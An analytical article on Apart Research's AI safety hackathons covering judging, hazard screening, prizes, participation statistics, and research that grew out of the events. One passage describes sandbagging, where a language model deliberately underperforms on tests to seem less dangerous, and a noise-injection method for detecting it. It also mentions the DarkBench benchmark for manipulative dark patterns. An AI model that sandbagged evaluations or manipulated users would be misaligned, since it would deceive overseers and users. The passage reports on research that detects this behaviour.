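Now that assigned judges have replaced peers, an expert who spends half an hour on a report may notice an unsupported claim that other entrants would miss. But in November 2022 an entry's score was the average of about nine people's ratings, which limited the influence of one harsh rater. Unless Apart assigns several judges to each report, a team that gets a strict or tired judge has no other scores to offset that judge's.

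### Findings that Apart keeps back

Some entries contain information hazards, which are true findings that could cause harm if published. Apart Research left one such entry out of its December 2022 results. By 2023 it had dealt with two major cases, possibly including this one. In its funding application that year, it warned that someone might use a project to break the law, or that a project might help make AI systems more capable.

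Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues described more detailed plans before the 2026 biosecurity hackathon. Reviewers would check submissions for information hazards before making anything public, and Apart would restrict access to code or data that made misuse easier. The programme also included a session on recognising dangerous findings and disclosing them responsibly.

Screening can conflict with reproducibility, which has been part of the judging since 2022. Publishing all of a project's code and data makes the work easiest to check, but also easiest to misuse. The Agent Security Hackathon's criteria only required that judges could review the code, which a team can arrange privately. Assigned judges also help limit misuse, because a small panel can read a dangerous project without showing it to every competitor. Under peer rating, other entrants read projects before the winners were known.

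### Cash, credits and a reward for referrals

The first jam paid $2,000 in prizes, and the December 2022 event paid $2,200. Apart Research's 2023 budget also allowed $2,000 per event. Prize money has varied more in 2026.

| Event | Cash prizes |
|---|---|
| Language models, September 2022 | $2,000 |
| AI testing, December 2022 | $2,200 |
| Technical AI governance, January–February 2026 | $2,000 |
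| Biosecurity, April 2026 | $6,000 |
| Swarm alignment, November 2026 | $4,000, plus $4,000 in Los Angeles |
| Agent attribution, December 2026 | $8,000, with more to come |

Prizes have not grown steadily. The technical governance event offered $2,000, the same as the first jam more than three years earlier, according to Trajectory Labs' *Technical AI Governance Hackathon*, an invitation to the Toronto site.

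In November 2026 Apart Research divided the main $4,000 into five prizes: $2,000, $1,000, $600 and two of $200. Each member of a first-place team of four would get $500.

For the December 2026 hackathon, Apart Research will distribute $8,000 in cash across the tracks. Each member of a winning team also gets $1,000 in credits from Adaption, in addition to the $500 in credits that everyone receives. Credits are worth less than cash to someone who doesn't plan to train a model, but they let a team continue its experiments after the weekend, and they also introduce Adaption's product to possible customers. The other sponsors are White Circle, which monitors and controls AI models in companies' products, Redberry Labs, which tests AI agents for risks, and the AI Alignment Foundation.

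People can also earn money by inviting others. They request a personal link, and if a friend who signs up through it wins a prize, the referrer receives the same amount. This rewards inviting one strong researcher more than inviting many beginners. If every winner had signed up through a link and Apart matched each person's share, the referral rewards would add $8,000 to the cost.

Winners also get a fast track into the Apart Fellowship, introductions to mentors and help preparing their reports for publication. At the biosecurity event, the best teams could instead take a fast track to a fellowship at CBAI, which sponsored the DNA screening track. In December, Abarian and Apart will also invite top teams to interviews or conversations about fellowships, and Apart is advertising a job researching AI-related cyber threats.

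## What the participation figures and later research show

About half of the people who signed up for the 2022 jams submitted a project. Apart published the numbers of sign-ups, submitters and entries for all three jams that year, but only some of these figures are available for later jams.

| Event | Sign-ups | Submitters | Entries | Sign-ups per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, September 2022 | 29 | 15 | 7 | 4.1 |
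| Interpretability, November 2022 | 147 | about 70 | 25 | 5.9 |
| AI testing, December 2022 | 63 | 34 | 11 | 5.7 |
| Mechanistic interpretability, January 2023 | – | – | 15 | – |
| AI governance, March 2023 | – | – | 47 | – |
| Global South, June 2026 | – | – | 216 | – |
| AI incident response, September 2026 | 971 | – | 234 | 4.1 |

The three 2022 events had 239 sign-ups, about 119 submitters and 43 entries in total. The share of sign-ups who submitted barely changed, at 52% in September, about 48% in November and 54% in December, even though November had five times as many sign-ups as September.

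The September 2026 figures come from Schipper, who doesn't give the number of submitters. Teams averaged 2.8 people in 2022 and 2.3 at the Bogotá site in June 2026. With teams of that size, 234 entries would have come from roughly 530 to 650 people, or 55 to 67% of sign-ups.

*Identifying semantic neurons, mechanistic circuits & interpretability web apps* (Kran and Nanda, 2023) counts 11 locations for the January 2023 jam. The known local entries came from only six of these, so at least four locations seem to have produced no entries.

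### Who counts as a participant

Apart's running totals are much larger than the numbers for single events, and they count "participants" without defining the word.

| Date of the total | Participants | Hackathons or events | Projects | Participants per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | over 900 | 13 | 168 | 5.4 |
| November 2025 | over 5,000 | 45 | 485 | 10.3 |
| Early 2026 | over 6,000 | 55 | – | – |
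| October 2026 | over 8,700 | over 50 | over 1,700 | 5.1 |

In its accounts of the first jams, Apart Research used "participants" for people who submitted something. The word can't have the same meaning in its later totals unless teams nearly doubled in size. In its 2023 funding application, Apart reported 168 projects and over 900 participants. At the 2022 rates of 5.6 sign-ups and 2.8 submitters per entry, 168 projects would correspond to about 930 sign-ups or 465 submitters. A 2024 hackathon on deception by language models had 189 participants and 21 entries, or nine people per entry, which is more than the six Apart had allowed in a team in 2022.

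The totals therefore probably count sign-ups, though I infer this from the ratios, and Apart may have counted differently in different years. If teams still average 2.3 to 2.8 members, the 1,700 projects that Apart Research reported in October 2026 list about 3,900 to 4,700 names.

The number of different people is smaller still, because some people enter more than once. Lucas Jun Koba Sato took part in the first two jams, and Alex Foote was among the winners in November and December 2022. The totals may count repeat entrants once per event.

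Apart Research's November 2025 total of 485 research reports doesn't fit the pattern. If that total covered every project, more than 1,200 others would need to have been submitted over the next 11 months. That is possible now that a single event can bring in over 200, but the same period added only about three participants per project, fewer than the 4.1 sign-ups per entry in September 2026. The 485 may leave out some submissions, such as the hundreds of test tasks that entrants wrote for METR.

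The number of events is also uncertain. Apart Research listed 55 events on its Meetup profile in early 2026, ten more than it had reported about two months earlier. In 2023 it had counted 13 hackathons but 69 events, apparently because it counted each local gathering as a separate event. A similar difference in counting may explain the gap between the later figures.

### A false fact that spread

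Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and Jochem Hölscher spent the November 2022 weekend on model editing, which changes a fact stored in a language model without retraining the whole model. They used ROME, a technique that adjusts the numbers in one layer of the network. After they edited the model to place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, it completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome".

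The team called this a "loud fact", because mentioning the Louvre was enough to bring up Rome in unrelated sentences. Edits also failed to change facts that should have followed from them. The model's outputs didn't place the Louvre in Italy, and editing in that Michelle Obama was married to Trump didn't make the model output that Trump was married to Michelle Obama.

ROME's inventors had measured specificity, meaning how well an edit leaves other facts unchanged, but their test prompts didn't mention the edited subject. The team proposed a harder measure, "Specificity+", and predicted that it would reveal the problem. Nanda, who judged the entry, called it a clever minimal example of a hole in the original measures and encouraged the team to publish it.

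Six months later, *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) reported a full version of the test. Kran and two other researchers had joined as authors, and according to the acknowledgements, the first experiments came from the hackathon. The existing benchmark, CounterFact, contains 21,919 false statements to edit into a model. For example, one edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English, and the benchmark then checks whether the model still gives Montesquieu's as French.

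The new version, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement in front of the question: "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The model passes if it gives the correct word, "French", a higher probability than the word from the edit, "English". The table shows the share of prompts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, passed.

| Editing method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Drop |
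|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Limited retraining of one layer | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The unedited model also did worse on the new test, probably because the word "English" had just appeared in its input. Only part of ROME's drop is therefore due to the edit. Subtracting the unedited model's drop of 0.20 leaves about 0.26 for ROME, 0.22 for MEMIT and only 0.05 for limited retraining. MEMIT did best on the old test and limited retraining did best on the new one, although retraining works less well when someone rephrases the edited fact.

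Comparing two words can still miss damage elsewhere. After the Louvre edit, the model also became more likely to produce related words such as "Vatican". The paper therefore added a measure that covers every word the model might produce next:

NKL = Σ P(w) × log(P(w) ÷ P\*(w))

Here P(w) is the probability of word w before the edit and P\*(w) is its probability afterwards. The sum is zero if the edit changes nothing and grows as the two sets of probabilities diverge. For GPT-J, mentioning the edited fact raised the measure about fivefold with ROME and elevenfold with MEMIT, compared with 1.6-fold for limited retraining.

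The paper tested one edit at a time and did not test dialogues. Its approach also depended on people reading outputs to find out how edits fail, which takes a lot of time.

### What other researchers did with it

In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) cited the paper and ran the same kind of test on 1,683 facts. GPT-J passed 62% of the prompts before editing and 30% after editing with ROME, very close to the earlier 63% and 33%. Some of the facts came from CounterFact too, so the check isn't fully independent.

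Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause and found that parts of the model's attention mechanism focused too much on the edited subject. When they copied in the unedited model's attention pattern, the wrong answers became less likely. They then developed a way to restrain those parts during an edit. In the best cases, it raised scores on the two main tests by 131% and 296%, while the edits' success rate fell by only 0.19%.

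Testing practice has changed less. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found common specificity tests still inadequate more than three years after the hackathon. They varied how strongly an editing method protected unrelated facts, by a factor of 10,000. The score on a test that compares the old and new answers, as CounterFact does, moved only from 89.7 to 87.1, while a measure of the same type as NKL rose from 0.015 to 0.552. Many researchers were still using tests that missed much of the problem the weekend project had identified.

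### The "an" neuron and two later papers

At the January 2023 jam, Joseph Miller and Clement Neo asked how GPT-2 decides between "a" and "an" when it produces only one word at a time. They describe the answer in *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* (2023), an extended write-up of their winning entry.

They gave the model a sentence about picking fruit from an apple tree, which it continued with "an". When they changed "apple" to "lemon", it continued with "a" instead. They then reran the lemon sentence while restoring parts of the network to their state during the apple sentence. Restoring a single neuron in layer 31 recovered 50% of the difference between the two outputs, and restoring the whole layer recovered 49%, so the rest of the layer contributed nothing useful here.

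Miller and Neo also ran about ten million tokens, or short pieces of text, through the model. The more active the neuron was, the more often the model predicted "an". But the word occurred 12,000 times in the text, and the model predicted it only 1,500 times. The neuron therefore partly explains when GPT-2 predicts "an", and Miller and Neo acknowledge that a full answer is still missing.

Nanda was surprised that the method worked so cleanly on one neuron. He found the restoration experiment convincing and the other evidence weaker. A reader questioned how Miller and Neo had measured the link between a neuron and a word, because a neuron's output weights can be made larger and its input weights smaller without changing what the network computes. Miller and Neo accepted that the input weights mattered and that they had not really examined them.

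Neo later worked on *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. A model sandbags when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could, for instance to seem less dangerous. Adding random noise to such a model can reveal the ability it was hiding. The project began at the 2024 deception hackathon as "Sandbagging Detection through Model Degradation", one of eight projects Apart highlighted out of 21.

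*DarkBench* (2025) is a benchmark that tests language models for dark patterns, which are design tricks that manipulate users. According to its acknowledgements, which don't name a weekend, the work originated at Apart's Sprints. Apart says the paper was selected for a talk at ICLR, another leading conference, which put it in the top 1.8%. The ethics statement warns that the choice and definition of the patterns may reflect the authors' biases.

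These are among the most successful projects. By November 2025 Apart had 22 peer-reviewed publications by fellows, compared with 485 hackathon reports. Even if each paper had started as a different hackathon report, fewer than one report in twenty would have led to a paper, and the share would be smaller if 485 is too low.

### What surveys and alumni can show about careers

The 28 people who answered a survey after the November 2022 jam put their chance of working on interpretability at 60% on average, up from 52.5%. Apart Research reported that the chance of working on AI safety rose by ten percentage points after the December event, and in its 2023 funding application it put the increase across its surveys at 9.15%.

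The 28 people who replied, out of about 70 submitters, may have been the most enthusiastic. If the other 42 hadn't changed their minds at all, the average increase among submitters would be 3 points instead of 7.5. There was also no comparison group, such as people who signed up but couldn't come, and no follow-up to see who took a job in the field. Participants who enjoyed the weekend may have felt differently a month later.

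The same application reported a "net promoter score" of 8.7 out of 10. Net promoter scores normally run from −100 to 100, so this is probably the average rating people gave when asked how likely they were to recommend the event. It suggests that they liked the weekend but doesn't show whether it changed their careers.

The events reach beginners. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI safety...* (2026) reports that 13 attendees answered a survey before the event. Nine had at most taken a course or read about AI safety, and two had published work in the field.

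Evidence about jobs comes mainly from individuals. In November 2025 Apart named six people as success stories:

- Cameron Tice founded Geodesic Research, which studies the written reasoning of AI models.
- Prithvi Shahani, from Tice's sandbagging team, got a job at Anthropic.
- Sami Jawhar joined METR, largely because of a hackathon project.
- Zainab Ali Majid moved from digital forensics to founding Asymmetric Security.
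- Philip Quirke had worked in IT with no AI experience and became a research lead at Martian.
- Luke Marks became a research fellow at Anthropic and estimated that Apart's fellowship had saved 1.5 to 2 years.

Jawhar's case is the most direct link between a hackathon weekend and a job. Marks credits the fellowship, which lasts several months, and Majid also drew on experience from it when making the move. Apart selects the strongest teams for these longer programmes, and some of their members would probably have found work in AI safety anyway.

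Apart had counted 30 placements at more than 20 organisations by November 2025. That is equal to 0.6% of its 5,000 participants, or 29% of its 105 fellows. Neither percentage is a success rate for the hackathons, because many participants never submitted anything and Apart didn't follow everyone. When a donor suggested in 2023 that Apart track careers, Kran replied that it hadn't had the capacity to do so comprehensively. In 2025 Apart said it was working on tracking them, and that organisers in Paris, at Georgia Tech and elsewhere had told it about more career changes, so 30 may be too low.

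### Does it matter if most entries are weak?

Schipper thought that two of the eight reports from September 2026 "stood up properly" and considered this normal for a weekend event that requires no background in the subject. In Schipper's first round of scoring, only three of the eight reached a 3 for execution, the level Apart describes as solid hackathon work. Two in eight is a very rough estimate of the share across the event, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 65%, even if these eight were a random sample and other judges would have agreed with Schipper.

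Prizewinning work has had serious flaws too. Foote's winning entry in November 2022 tried to show what makes a neuron respond to a word by removing or replacing the words around that word. Nanda liked the project but pointed out that this kind of model processes text from left to right. A neuron's response to a word can't depend on later words, so changing them can't show what causes the response.

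The December honourable mention was "This Is Fine", a benchmark that trained models on wrong answers and gave the best scores to those whose performance fell least. A reader objected that this rewarded slow learning, since a model that always answered "42", whatever data it was trained on, would get a perfect score. The reader suggested training the model separately on good and bad data and comparing how much it learned from each.

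At the first jam, a team raised a model's accuracy on one task from 35% to 81% by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. A reader asked whether a random phrase would have worked as well, since any interruption might have broken the misleading pattern in the examples. The team had not made that comparison, which a team can easily overlook in two days.

Renan Araujo had doubts about publishing such work but acknowledged that conference and journal reviewers could improve it. Kran argued that people underrate academic publishing as a way to develop research, because it sets a deadline and requires a finished product. Teams often produce code, a website and a talk along with the paper. The model-editing project supports this argument, since its team spent months turning one striking example into a test on three models, with an unedited model for comparison.

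Many entries never become papers and so are never peer reviewed. Apart defends these by arguing that the weekends are mainly a way to find talent. Replying to critics in 2025, it said that hackathons let people try research without being screened by CV, and that most of its staff time went into the longer programmes. Araujo also didn't consider the quality of the reports central to Apart's impact.

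If the hackathons are meant to find talent, a large share of weak entries is acceptable as long as the judges recognise the promising teams. Apart could test this by comparing the later careers of teams that narrowly made it into the fellowship and teams that narrowly missed it, but it would first need to track both groups.
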